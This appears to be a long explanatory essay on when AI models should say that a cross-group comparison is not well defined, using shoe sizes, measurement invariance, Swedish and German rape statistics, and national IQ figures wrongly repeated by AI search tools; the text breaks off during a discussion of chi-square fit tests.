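# When an AI system should say that a requested quantity is not well defined

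## What it means for a quantity to be well defined across groups

People ask AI assistants which of two countries has more crime, which nation is happier, or whether one population scores higher than another on a test. An assistant can usually find a number for each group and report which is larger, but whether that answers the question depends on where the numbers came from. A quantity is well defined across groups when one definition refers to the same attribute in each group. Two figures are comparable when a reader can take the difference between them as a difference in that attribute. If either condition fails, an assistant can mislead even when it copies both figures correctly from good sources.

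Shoe sizes from different systems can't be compared directly. If one man wears a British 8.5 and another wears an American 9, ranking their foot lengths by those numbers gets the order backwards, even though both labels are accurate. American men's sizes run one above British ones, so the American 9 is a British 8. In the conversion tables of ISO's *Footwear — Sizing — Conversion of sizing systems* (2015), a British 8 fits a foot of 262.5 mm and a British 8.5 fits one of 266.8 mm.

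For a foot of length l in millimetres, the British adult size is f(l) = (l + 16.94) / 8.47 − 25, and the American men's size is g(l) = f(l) + 1. Because f increases with l, comparing two British sizes puts the feet in the right order by length. Comparing a British size with an American one may not, unless we first subtract 1 from the American size. This conversion is easy because both systems are based on foot length, which a shop assistant can measure with a ruler. ISO's *Footwear — Sizing — Conversion of sizing systems* (2023) also aligns the national systems through foot length.

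Theorists of measurement hold more generally that a relation among numbers is informative only insofar as it mirrors a relation among the objects measured. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of length, where "bigger than" among numbers has to mirror "longer than" among objects. Some numerical relations have no such counterpart. Sixty is twice thirty, but an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. So figures may support a claim about which of two quantities is higher without supporting a claim about how many times higher it is.

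### When there is no ruler

Psychologists use the word "construct" for an attribute, such as happiness, that they suppose people have, often in varying degrees, but cannot observe directly. They can observe indicators, such as a person's answer to a question about how satisfied she is with her life. A measure is the whole procedure that turns indicators into a number, including the wording of the questions and the rule for adding up the answers. The joint testing Standards of the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME) use "construct" slightly more broadly, for any characteristic that a test is designed to measure, including mathematics achievement as well as depression.

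Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. The Standards define validity in general similarly, but also tie it to the score's proposed use. Shepard (2016) describes the Standards' definition as a consensus that emerged from a century of disagreement.

The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. No single observation can settle which it measures, so the investigator has to combine several. Suppose that X also correlates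 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain the whole pattern, but ambition would not. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the system of laws that links it to other constructs and to observations.

Very different procedures can measure the same quantity in different groups. No one instrument measures the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, but physicists treat both as temperature because a well-supported theory ties the two procedures to one quantity. One word can also cover two constructs. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness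 will convince the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl also admitted that psychology's theoretical networks are full of gaps, which leaves its constructs loosely defined, so there will sometimes be no sharp answer to whether two groups have the same construct.

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test. The same test can therefore give sound scores in one population and misleading ones in another, so whether the scores keep their meaning has to be tested with evidence each time. He wrote that a measure can go wrong by leaving out part of the construct or by including something irrelevant to it. For example, a science test written in difficult prose also measures reading skill, so pupils with limited English get science scores that are too low. Yet the same scores might fairly predict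 who will pass a course that demands both science and reading. Whether the score gap between two groups of pupils is informative therefore depends on the question being asked. Messick extended this reasoning beyond psychological tests to social indicators such as school dropout rates.

The science test lacks measurement invariance, the property that people with the same level of a construct have the same expected scores whichever group they belong to. Researchers can test for it, usually with statistical models of how the separate answers relate to the construct. *Advancing Comparative Research*, an editorial on survey methods (Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues, 2026), reports that cross-cultural data have frequently failed such tests. Researchers still disagree about how much a failure should count against a comparison.

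### Four situations

An assistant that cannot support an unqualified number may be in any of four situations. They are easy to confuse, and each needs a different reply.

Sometimes a quantity is defined but unknown. Suppose a user asks which of two medieval villages had the taller inhabitants, and neither village left records or graves. The question has an answer, because someone could have measured the villagers when they were alive. The AI system should say that nobody knows, and give a rough estimate if indirect evidence supports one. Calling the quantity undefined would be wrong, and it would discourage people from looking for evidence.

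Sometimes a question is underspecified, meaning that it has several answers because a needed detail is missing. For example, "Which country is richer, India or Switzerland?" could refer to total or per-person income. India has the larger economy, but Switzerland has far more income per person. An assistant can ask which the user means, but giving both answers with their labels is usually quicker. The ambiguity matters only when it changes the answer, so the assistant needs to do neither if the user asks about Switzerland and Malawi, because Switzerland is ahead on both measures.

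A quantity may also be well defined but measured differently in each group. Leitgöb and colleagues give the example of youth crime in two countries, where one counts offenders aged 10 to 16 and the other counts those aged 12 to 18. They class this as a mismatch between populations rather than a fault in a survey question, but the effect on the reader is the same. In an invented example, both countries have equal numbers of children at each age and the same rates of offending: 10 offenders per thousand at ages 10 and 11, 40 per thousand from 12 to 16, and 80 per thousand at 17 and 18. The first country will report about 31 per thousand and the second about 51, which is over 60 per cent higher solely because of the age limits. If both countries publish figures by single year of age, an assistant can compare ages 12 to 16 and find 40 per thousand in each. Otherwise, it should give the two figures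 with their age ranges and warn that the gap may reflect the definitions.

The hardest case is when no common quantity exists. Leitgöb and colleagues cite research on "happiness", which people in some cultures understand as a personal achievement and people in others as connectedness with those around them. If the difference goes deep enough, the two national averages do not measure the same attribute, and a larger survey with the same questions will not change that. An assistant should then decline to rank the countries on happiness and explain why. It can still report what share of each population chose a given answer to a given question, because that describes the answers rather than happiness itself. The example is debatable, because two cultures might disagree about what brings happiness while meaning the same thing by the word, in which case a common quantity would exist.

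Underspecified questions and missing common quantities both involve a word with more than one meaning. Checking whether any one meaning applies to both groups helps tell them apart. Total income and income per person each apply to both India and Switzerland, so a question about which has the higher income is underspecified. In the happiness case, on the strong reading, neither meaning applies to both populations, so they have no common quantity to compare.

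Other cases fall between faulty measurement and a missing quantity. The Association for Psychological Science's *Testing for Measurement Invariance* describes a widely used mood questionnaire that counts shame and guilt as negative feelings. People in collectivistic cultures tend to see both somewhat positively, as part of self-improvement, so a total that includes them does not mean quite the same thing across cultures. A researcher repaired the questionnaire by developing an international version without the items whose meaning shifted.

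### What a comparative question takes for granted

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted, and it must be true for any direct answer to be right. The philosopher P. F. Strawson considered the sentence "The king of France is wise" at a time when France had no king. Bertrand Russell's theory makes such a sentence false. On Strawson's account, the sentence presupposes that there is a king, and without one it is neither true nor false (Cohen 2008, *Strawson*).

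Turning a statement into a question generally preserves its presuppositions. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition*, still presupposes that somebody stole them. The encyclopedia's *Questions* gives a definition from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, in which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. They called a reply that denies the presupposition a corrective answer, such as "The meeting did not take place" in response to "Was there a quorum at the meeting?"

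The question "Which group is higher on X, A or B?" has two direct answers, "A" and "B". For either to be true, X must be something both groups have, the groups must not be tied, and they must share a scale, which need only be a single ordering from less X to more X that includes both. If the groups have no common X, Strawson would call both answers neither true nor false and Russell would call both false. On either view, the only good reply is one that corrects the assumption that there is a common X.

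An assistant that answers by comparing two published figures also assumes that the figures are on the same scale. The question "Which man has the longer foot?" is well defined and has a true answer, but that answer can't be read off the men's printed shoe sizes if the sizes are on different scales. An assistant should therefore convert the figures or give a warning when a quantity is measured differently in each group, and object to the question when the groups have no common quantity to compare.

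An AI system abstains when it declines to give the direct answer requested, with or without an explanation. "I can't help with that" is an abstention, and so is a paragraph on why two crime rates count different acts, though the explanation is much more useful to the person who asked. A qualified answer gives the conclusion the evidence supports and states which wider conclusion it does not support. For example, "The second country reports the higher rate, but it counts older teenagers, so this does not show that its young people offend more."

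Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If an assistant gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence each, it is well calibrated when about eighty are correct. The idea suits quantities that are defined but unknown, because an answer can later turn out right or wrong. It does not apply where no common quantity exists. An answer such as "80 per cent sure that country A is happier" cannot be counted as right or wrong, because nothing could show which it was.

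### Two errors

The obvious error is to give a meaningless number by ranking two groups on figures that use different scales or measure different constructs. The opposite error is a false alarm, which means refusing a sound comparison. A cautious assistant can raise many false alarms, because almost any two measurements differ in some respect.

ISO said in 2015 that shoe size conversion has "no exact solution", because the national systems developed separately and use steps of different lengths. An assistant should still answer when asked whether a man in an American 12 has longer feet than a man in a British 6. The American 12 is a British 11, which fits a foot of about 288 mm, while the British 6 fits one of about 246 mm. Half a size is roughly 4 mm, so no plausible conversion error could close that 42 mm gap. A caveat is reasonable when comparing an American 9 with a British 8.5, where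 the gap is about 4 mm.

A test of whether an assistant can recognize faulty comparisons between groups has to include sound ones too. Otherwise, an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score.

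## Reported rapes in Sweden and Germany: different laws and counting rules

An AI assistant asked "Does Sweden have the highest rape rate in Europe?" could easily answer from police records. In 2024 police recorded 45,288 rapes in France, 14,266 in Germany and 9,309 in Sweden, according to Greek Reporter (2026). Sweden has by far the smallest population of the three, so its rate is the highest, at roughly 88 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 66 in France and 17 in Germany. Sweden also had the EU's highest rate of sexual violence of all kinds in 2023, with 193 offences per 100,000 people, while Hungary had the lowest, with 6, according to Kildare Nationalist's *Ireland among EU countries with highest rate of violent assaults, figures show*.

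Sweden's recorded rate of rape is five times Germany's, and its recorded rate of sexual violence is some thirty times Hungary's. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, warns beside its figures that differences in law, police recording and reporting behaviour can limit comparability, so the figures may not show how much more common these crimes are in Sweden. The warning leaves open how much of the gap those differences explain. People often ask Brå, Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention, this question, and two of its researchers, Holmberg and Lewenhagen (2020), tried to answer it in *Reported and cleared rapes in Europe*.

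### How an assault becomes a statistic

Legal definitions of rape differ between countries. Holmberg and Lewenhagen found that many European countries required violence, while others also included the exploitation of someone in a particularly vulnerable situation, such as a person who is very drunk. Sweden's law included both. About 40 per cent of the rapes of women reported there in 2016 involved the exploitation of such a situation without violence. A country with a narrower law may still punish those acts as a different crime, but its rape figures will not include them. Changes in the law also make a country's figures harder to compare over time. Sweden widened its definition in 2005, and reported rapes rose in the following years, according to The Local's *Why Sweden is NOT the 'rape capital of the world'*.

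Swedish police record a rape whenever someone reports one. Police in many other countries leave out reports they disbelieve or that seem to fall short of the legal definition, and in some countries they record an offence only once an investigation supports it. A Swedish report stays in the statistics even if investigators later conclude that no crime took place, as Brå explains in its advice on international comparisons. Swedish statisticians also usually count attempts together with completed offences, while those in several other countries list attempts separately or leave them out.

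Countries also differ in what they count. If a woman tells the police that her partner raped her every day for a fortnight, Swedish officers would record 14 offences, in an example from The Local, while officers elsewhere might record one. Counting victims would also give one, and the European Institute for Gender Equality counts victims in *Indicator 8*, its measure of rapes reported to the police. Sweden also records every offence in the year it is reported, which can distort the national total. Brå points out that a single case sometimes adds hundreds or thousands of offences that took place over many years.

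These rules affect the figures only when someone goes to the police. Holmberg and Lewenhagen thought that victims in Sweden were relatively likely to do so, because the country ranks high on trust in the justice system, rejection of myths about rape, and gender equality, all of which tend to go with higher reporting. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true number of rapes in any country, so the share reported to the police can't be calculated.

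The effects multiply. Let V be the number of people per 100,000 who experience rape in a year, as national law defines it. Let s be the share of them who report it, a the share of those reports that police record as rape, and n the average number of offences that police count for each recorded report. The published rate is then

R = V × s × a × n.

In two invented countries, the same acts happen equally often, to 100 people in every 100,000. In the first, the law covers all 100 cases, 20 per cent of victims report, and police record every report and count 1.5 offences for each. The published rate is 30 per 100,000. In the second, the law covers only the 60 cases that involved violence, 15 per cent of victims report, and police record 80 per cent of the reports and count each one once. The published rate is 7.2 per 100,000. The first country appears to have over four times as much rape, although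 none of these factors is more than two thirds higher there.

### Sweden's figure under German rules

Brå recalculated Sweden's reported rapes for 2016 using Germany's law and its way of keeping statistics. The number fell by three quarters, as Lewenhagen explains in Brå's *Difficult to compare rape statistics in European countries*. That would put Sweden around the middle of the European range. The Local puts Sweden's preliminary rate for 2016 at 67 reported rapes per 100,000 people, and a quarter of that is about 17.

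The legal definition probably doesn't account for the whole fall. If the narrower law removed every non-violent case, and those made up 40 per cent of reports, 60 out of every 100 would remain. Counting rules would have to remove another 35 to leave 25. This split is rough, because the 40 per cent refers only to rapes of women and German law may not have excluded all non-violent cases. Still, it suggests counting rules matter about as much as the definition.

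The middle ranking deserves less weight than the comparison with Germany because it compares a Swedish figure under German rules with other countries' figures under their own rules, and some of those countries may count more narrowly or more broadly than Germany does. The recalculation also doesn't adjust for willingness to report, so the result is still a rate of reported rapes rather than of all rapes.

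After the adjustment, Sweden still had more reported rapes than countries in southern and eastern Europe, such as Spain, Portugal, Poland and Greece. Holmberg and Lewenhagen could not rule out that more rapes really take place in Sweden. They also thought that Swedish women might be more likely to go to the police, tell an interviewer, or recognise what happened to them as a crime.

The same study also compares the share of reported rapes that police clear up. In 2017 the official clearance rate was 80 per cent in Germany, 57 per cent in Denmark, about a third in Norway, 11 per cent in Sweden and 3 per cent in England and Wales. These rates depend partly on counting rules, so they don't by themselves show that German detectives are far better at clearing up rapes than Swedish ones. In some countries a case counts as cleared once police have identified a suspect, while in Sweden a prosecutor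 has to bring charges. Police who record every allegation also have a larger total to divide by, which lowers their rate.

After adjustments like those for reported rapes, the five clearance rates ranged from 7 to 13 per cent. Sweden and Germany were both at 7 per cent, which moved Germany from the highest rate to joint lowest. The adjusted rates are averages for 2013 to 2017, so they aren't exactly comparable with the 2017 figures, but a difference of a few years is unlikely to explain Germany's drop from 80 per cent to 7.

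### Asking women directly

Victim surveys don't rely on police records. Researchers ask a random sample of people in each country the same questions about specific acts, so the answers depend less on national law or on what each person understands by "rape". Brå judged that a well-run European survey would be a better guide to incidence than police statistics, though not infallible.

The latest suitable survey Brå had was from 2012, by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). FRA asked women whether anyone had forced them into sexual intercourse since they were 15, by holding them down or using some other violence. The share who said yes ranged from 3 per cent in Croatia to 14 per cent in the Netherlands. It was 11 per cent in Sweden and between 10 and 12 per cent in nine other countries. Brå took this as evidence that Sweden did not stand out from the rest of north-western Europe.

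FRA and EIGE's *EU Gender-based Violence Survey* (2026) reports that 21.9 per cent of women in Sweden have experienced rape, the highest share in the EU, compared with 9.9 per cent in Germany and 9.2 per cent in the EU as a whole. Sweden also has the highest share for rape involving force or threats. The survey draws on 114,023 interviews with women across the EU, mostly from a first wave that ran from September 2020 to March 2024. An assistant that relies on Brå's 2020 study to say that Sweden is unremarkable in victim surveys is now out of date.

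| Country | Any rape | Rape with force or threats | How women took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 21.9% | 9.8% | Web | 21.5% |
| Finland | 15.5% | 6.0% | Web | 30.6% |
| Denmark | 15.4% | 7.0% | Web | 31.8% |
| Luxembourg | 15.3% | 6.9% | Web | 19.3% |
| Hungary | 13.6% | 5.9% | In person, partly self-completed | 42.7% |
| Germany | 9.9% | 6.0% | In person, partly self-completed | 27.2% |
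| Bulgaria | 2.3% | 1.3% | In person or web | 67.7% |

The prevalence figures, from FRA and EIGE, cover women's lifetime experiences, and the response rates come from Eurostat. The comparison also depends on the definition of rape. Sweden's figure is 2.2 times Germany's for any rape, but 1.6 times for rape with force or threats. More than half of the Swedish women who described a rape described one without force or threats. Both ratios are well below the five to one in the 2024 police figures, although the ratio of lifetime shares need not match the ratio of annual rates.

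How women were surveyed may explain some of the remaining difference. The four countries with the highest figures all used only web questionnaires, whereas women in Germany met an interviewer and filled in the most sensitive parts themselves. FRA and EIGE caution that some people find it easier to disclose such experiences without an interviewer present, while an interviewer's encouragement helps others. Web questionnaires can't explain all of the difference, because the Netherlands also used only these and came tenth of the 26 countries with data, at 11.5 per cent, behind Hungary and Slovakia, where interviewers met women in person.

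In both Finland and Sweden, the 2012 survey was conducted face to face and the new one online. Among women who had ever had a partner, the share who said that a partner had forced them into intercourse rose from 4.1 to 7.4 per cent in Sweden and fell from 4.3 to 3.8 per cent in Finland. The new question also mentioned threats, unlike the old one, so even these figures are only loosely comparable.

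Lifetime figures should change slowly, because most of the women eligible for the second survey were already adults at the time of the first. Yet the Dutch figure fell from 14 per cent for forced intercourse in 2012 to 11.5 per cent in the second survey, even though the later figure covers every kind of rape. Sweden's figure for force or threats, 9.8 per cent, is close to its 11 per cent in 2012. Sweden therefore seems to have moved to the top of that list more because figures fell elsewhere than because its own rose, and changes in method could explain much of the fall elsewhere.

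Low response rates add to the doubt. Only about one in five of the Swedish women selected took part, and about one in four of the German women. The figures are too high if victims were more likely than others to respond, and too low if they were less likely. Most countries gave the survey a neutral name, such as a survey on health or safety, which should have made it harder for women to base their decision to respond on its subject.

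Eurostat also warns that the results depend on how willing women are to disclose violence. Researchers have long discussed a "Nordic paradox", in which countries with high gender equality also have high reported levels of violence against women. In the new survey, the correlation between equality scores and reported sexual violence is 0.46 among the more equal countries and −0.25 among the less equal ones. FRA and EIGE take this to suggest that equality makes women more willing or able to disclose. That is plausible, but the positive correlation would also appear if sexual violence really were more common in the more equal countries.

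The survey gives some idea of how much reporting behaviour could affect the police figures. Across the EU, women whose most recent experience of violence by someone other than a partner was a rape reported it to the police in 12.2 per cent of cases. For rape by a current partner, the figure was 3.5 per cent. When so few victims report, a modest difference in the percentage who do has a large effect on the recorded rate. If 6 per cent report in one country and 12 per cent in another, the second will have twice the recorded rate even if rape is equally common in both.

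### Changing laws and a common classification

Brå's recalculation can't be applied directly to the latest police figures because it used data from 2016, before Sweden changed its rape law. *Application and consequences of the consent law* (Holmberg, 2025) explains that the law has been based on the absence of consent since 1 July 2018. Before that, prosecutors had to show violence, threats or a particularly vulnerable situation. Brå expected the change to affect the number of recorded rapes, so dividing Sweden's 2024 rate by four would not give the rate under German rules.

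France, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands have also introduced consent-based laws since 2023, according to a Swedish member of the European Parliament quoted in *Sexual violence and rape offences are rising in the EU* (Trindade Pereira, 2026). Opposition from several governments kept a common definition of rape out of the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, but in 2026 the Parliament voted for a consent-based definition. If the laws converge, one source of difference between countries' figures will shrink. Until then, each reform may cause a jump in one country's figures that does not reflect a change in how often rape occurs.

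The International Classification of Crime for Statistical Purposes, which the UN Statistical Commission endorsed in 2015, sorts offences by the act involved, whatever each country's law calls them. This helps when two countries record the same act under different names, but it can't add reports that the police never recorded or show how many acts a single entry covers.

### Answering the question

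The number of women in a country who experience sexual penetration without their consent in a given year is definite, even though nobody knows it. Researchers can use this definition in both Sweden and Germany, or a narrower one that requires force. The user's question is therefore underspecified, and the available measurements are poor, but either definition gives a quantity that can be compared between the two countries. An assistant that replied "rape rates cannot be compared between countries" would wrongly treat the quantity as undefined and withhold useful survey evidence.

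An AI system should not apply the same caution to every question about crime. Homicide figures are less affected by these problems because police learn of most killings without relying on the victim to report them. Recorded homicides in the EU fell by 11 per cent between 2014 and 2024, while recorded rapes rose by 150 per cent. Eurostat suggests that growing awareness may have contributed to the rise in recorded sexual violence.

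One weak reply to the original question is "Yes. Swedish police recorded about 88 rapes per 100,000 people in 2024, roughly five times the German rate." The numbers are right, but the "yes" doesn't follow from them. "No, that is a myth caused by the way Sweden counts" is also weak. The Local flatly rejected the claim that Sweden is a "rape capital", a position that was easier to defend before the newer survey came out.

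A good reply might read:

> Sweden is at or near the top for rapes recorded by police, but those records don't measure how many rapes happen. Sweden has a broad legal definition, and its police record every report and count repeated rapes separately. When Sweden's crime prevention council recalculated the 2016 figures using German law and counting rules, the Swedish number fell by three quarters. Surveys that ask women about specific acts are a better guide. In the latest EU survey, 22% of women in Sweden, the highest figure, said they had experienced rape at some point in their lives, including rape without force, compared with 10% in Germany. Some of that gap may come from how the survey was carried out or how willing women were to answer. So Sweden may well have a higher rate than Germany, but we can't tell from this evidence how much higher, or whether Sweden's rate is the highest in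 Europe.

If the user had asked whether Swedish or German police record more rapes per person, the assistant should have just said that Swedish police do, because that question is about the records themselves.

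## National IQ figures in AI search answers: testing whether scores mean the same thing

Intelligence is a construct that researchers can only infer from how people do on a set of questions, so a score depends on the questions as well as on the person. This means nobody can recount intelligence the way they could recount crimes. If two police forces count rapes differently, a researcher with access to both sets of files could recount the acts under one rule.

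In October 2024 the magazine Wired reported that AI search tools were giving exact average IQs for countries. Patrik Hermansson, who studies racism for the British campaign group Hope Not Hate, had typed "Pakistan IQ" into Google. AI Overviews, which generates answers to searches, gave 80, according to Mind Matters' *Why Google Search does not sum up the world's knowledge*. It gave 45.07 for Sierra Leone and 75.2 for Kenya. Hermansson recognised the numbers because he was trying to debunk their source, a dataset published by the psychologist Richard Lynn. Wired confirmed his findings, and People of Color in Tech (2024) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and the search engine Perplexity also drew on Lynn.

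Asher (2026) explains in *'It's rigged'* that test makers set the IQ scale so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. That makes the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, about 15 points. A score of 45.07 is nearly 3.7 standard deviations below average, and on a bell curve only about one person in 8,000 scores that low. Taken literally, Google's answer meant that a typical Sierra Leonean would come last, or close to it, among 8,000 people from the population used to set the scale. That is implausible for a country full of farmers, traders and schoolteachers, and it was reason enough to check where the figure came from before repeating it, especially to two decimal places.

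Google's defence was that the web offers little good material on some subjects, according to the Wired story cited in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'*. The defence has some merit, since none of the links led to an academic source when Mind Matters ran the Pakistan and Sierra Leone searches on a smaller search engine. But it is a poor excuse for a tool that writes answers, because readers can at least judge a list of dubious links, and they have very little to judge when they see "45.07".

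Quoting more sources doesn't solve the problem. In *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity promote debunked scientific racism in AI search results*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one user tried the search engine Kagi. Its summary gave Sierra Leone's average IQ as 45.07 according to some sources and 91 according to others, a difference of three standard deviations. The summary improved on Google's answer by pointing out the discrepancy, but it gave the user no reason to believe either number.

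AI systems have changed much since 2024, so these searches are weak evidence of how current assistants would answer. In a more recent, informal test, a YouTuber gave seven AI models transcripts of Donald Trump's interviews and asked for his IQ, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Very Own Truth Social AI Evaluates His Interview Transcripts* (2026). Five gave scores, ranging from 80 to 110, and two declined. The 30-point spread suggests that the five were guessing. Declining was the better answer, because an interview is not an IQ test and there are no norms for scoring one.

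### Who took the tests

Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published their national IQs in 2002, in *IQ and the Wealth of Nations*. They had test results for only 81 of the 185 countries on their list. They estimated scores for the other 104 from those of countries they considered similar, often neighbours. These estimates don't measure how people in those 104 countries perform on tests.

Figures for the measured countries also have problems. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, told Retraction Watch in *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database* that some of the samples contain too many children or too many people from rural areas. Suppose half of a country's people live in villages and average 84 on some test, while the half in towns average 96. The national average is 90, but a sample that is four-fifths villagers will average about 86.4.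 Testing ten times as many people in the same proportions would reduce the margin of error but leave the average at about 86.4.

Riot IQ's *Average IQ by Country* adds that many of the samples were tiny and that the tests came from different decades. The dates matter because average scores on the same test rose in many countries during the twentieth century, by roughly three points a decade. People who take a test 30 years after it was normed may therefore average about nine points more than people who took it when it was new. Riot IQ sells IQ tests, so it has a commercial interest in saying that professional tests work well for the populations they were normed on. It has less to gain from criticizing the country rankings.

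In a 2010 critique, the statistician Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues failed to replicate the dataset's low estimates for Africans. They called how Lynn selected studies "unsystematic" and too vague for anyone else to repeat. Lynn's colleague David Becker has since revised the dataset. Wicherts told Retraction Watch that Becker had dealt with some of the problems but that the new versions inherited many of the basic flaws, and he would not recommend them for research until somebody had validated them rigorously. Sear goes further and sees "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever" in the database. An assistant doesn't have to choose between these views, since neither supports presenting one of the figures as a country's average IQ.

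Sear has been asking journals to retract papers that rely on the data. By late 2025 she had listed 174 such studies and written to editors at 18 journals, which had led to two retractions. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024) describes one of them, a 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* that found infectious disease to be the best predictor of a country's average IQ, ahead of education and national wealth. In a separate case, researchers withdrew their *Psychological Science* article on intelligence and homicide, citing problems in measuring national differences in IQ, according to Replication Index's *Statues are falling but intelligence researchers cling to their racist past* (2020). The publisher Elsevier told Retraction Watch that its review of the database was nearly complete.

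A paper that takes its national IQs from Lynn can't confirm them. An AI system that searches the literature could still mistake those 174 papers for broad support, because many of them passed peer review and they come from several disciplines. One researcher on Sear's list told Retraction Watch anonymously that they had been focused on economic growth when writing those papers and weren't fully aware of the controversy. An assistant should trace each figure to the people who took the test, and count all the papers that rely on the same dataset as one source.

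Better sampling would show how well each country's population does on a test, but not whether a difference in scores is a difference in intelligence. Even if a research team tested 5,000 randomly chosen adults in each of two countries, in the same year and with the same test, the questions might not work the same way in both places.

### From a construct to a score

Researchers usually study this with a factor model, which describes how a person's answer to each item depends on the construct. An item can be a single question or a group of questions with its own score. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the standard version. In words, it is

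item score = intercept + loading × construct + error.

The loading is how much the expected item score rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected item score for someone whose construct level is zero. Error covers everything else, such as a lucky guess or a misread instruction, and averages to zero over many people.

In symbols, for person i in group g,

y = ν_g + λ_g η_i + ε_i,

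where ν_g is the item's intercept, λ_g its loading and η_i the person's level of the construct. If α_g is the group's average level of the construct, the group's average item score is

μ_g = ν_g + λ_g α_g.

Two groups can therefore have different averages on an item because their construct levels, loadings, or intercepts differ. A published national average is a single number, so it doesn't separate these causes.

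Measurement invariance is easy to confuse with equality between groups, and that confusion is harmful on this subject. An invariant test can still show a real difference between groups, while a test that lacks invariance can produce a false difference or hide a real one. Finding that a test is not invariant therefore doesn't show that the groups are equal, only that its scores don't justify a conclusion either way.

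### Three levels of invariance

Configural invariance requires only that the same items measure the same constructs in every group. Suppose four sets of arithmetic problems all reflect one ability among pupils tested in their first language. Among pupils tested in their second language, scores on the two wordiest sets may also reflect reading ability. The test then measures one thing in the first group and two in the second, so a total score doesn't mean the same thing in both. To test for configural invariance, researchers check whether the same model fits the data well in each group and whether each item has a reasonable loading, meaning that it is related strongly enough to its construct. If so, they can say that the items have the same structure in both groups, but they can't yet compare how much of the ability each group has.

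Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that a one-unit change in the construct shifts answers to an item by the same amount in each group. Researchers can then compare how variables are related in each group. Leitgöb and colleagues use the example of age and attitudes to immigration. Suppose ten extra years of age go with a rise of 0.5 in opposition to immigration in both Germany and the United States. If a survey item has a loading of 1 in Germany and 0.5 in the United States, the answers will rise by 0.5 in Germany and only 0.25 in the United States, and age will seem to have half the effect in the United States. Equal loadings prevent this error, but they don't permit a comparison of averages, since people in one country may give higher answers at the same level of opposition.

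Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which lets researchers read a difference between group averages as a difference in the construct. Ranking countries by IQ depends on this level of invariance.

Thermometers roughly illustrate the three levels. Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers both respond to temperature, but their degrees differ in size. Celsius and Kelvin have units of the same size but different zeros, so a rise of five is the same change on both, although 20 °C is warmer than 290 K. Readings can be compared directly only when both thermometers use the same scale. Comparing test scores is harder, because physicists know how to convert between temperature scales, whereas nobody knows in advance whether two groups' scores need converting or how to do it.

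### A gap that comes from two items

A hypothetical test illustrates the effect of unequal intercepts. It has four items, each with a loading of 1 in both groups, and both groups average 2 on the construct. The only difference is that items 3 and 4 have intercepts 0.6 lower in group B.

| Item | Intercept in A | Intercept in B | Average score in A | Average score in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
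| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Whole test | | | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Group B's average is 0.3 lower even though the groups do not differ in the construct. If total scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, this gap equals 4.5 points on the IQ scale. Testing a million people in each group would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

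Items 3 and 4 have item bias, meaning that people with the same level of the construct do worse on them if they belong to group B. Perhaps the items are puzzles with abstract shapes, which schools teach pupils to solve in A but not in B. A gap between the groups on an item doesn't by itself show bias, because if people in A had more of the construct, they would do better on unbiased items too. A hard item isn't biased if it is equally hard for equally able people in both groups.

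### Fitting the model to several groups at once

The usual test of whether scores mean the same thing across groups is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which goes back to a 1971 paper by Karl Jöreskog. A researcher specifies which items belong to which construct, and software finds the intercepts, loadings and construct levels that come closest to reproducing the items' averages and covariances (how far each pair of items rises and falls together). The researcher then refits the model with the loadings forced to be equal across groups, then with the intercepts forced to be equal too, and checks how much worse the fit becomes at each step.

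In the invented test, requiring equal loadings doesn't worsen the model's fit, because the loadings really are equal. Requiring equal intercepts does worsen it, because the model can then account for a gap between groups only by a difference in the construct, which would produce the same gap on every item. The real gaps are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6. If the items are equally precise, the best-fitting single gap is 0.3, which is off by 0.3 on every item. With a large enough sample, a test of the model's fit will detect this error.

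Researchers first judged the loss of fit with a chi-square difference test, which asks whether the loss is larger than chance would produce. Leitgöb and colleagues report that this test is often too strict and depends on sample size. With four items, the cut-off for the step to equal intercepts is about 7.8 at the usual 5 per cent level. A small departure from invariance that adds 3 to the statistic with 300 people will add about 30 with 3,000. Researchers can therefore reject invariance over a trivial difference if their sample is large, or miss a serious difference if it is small.

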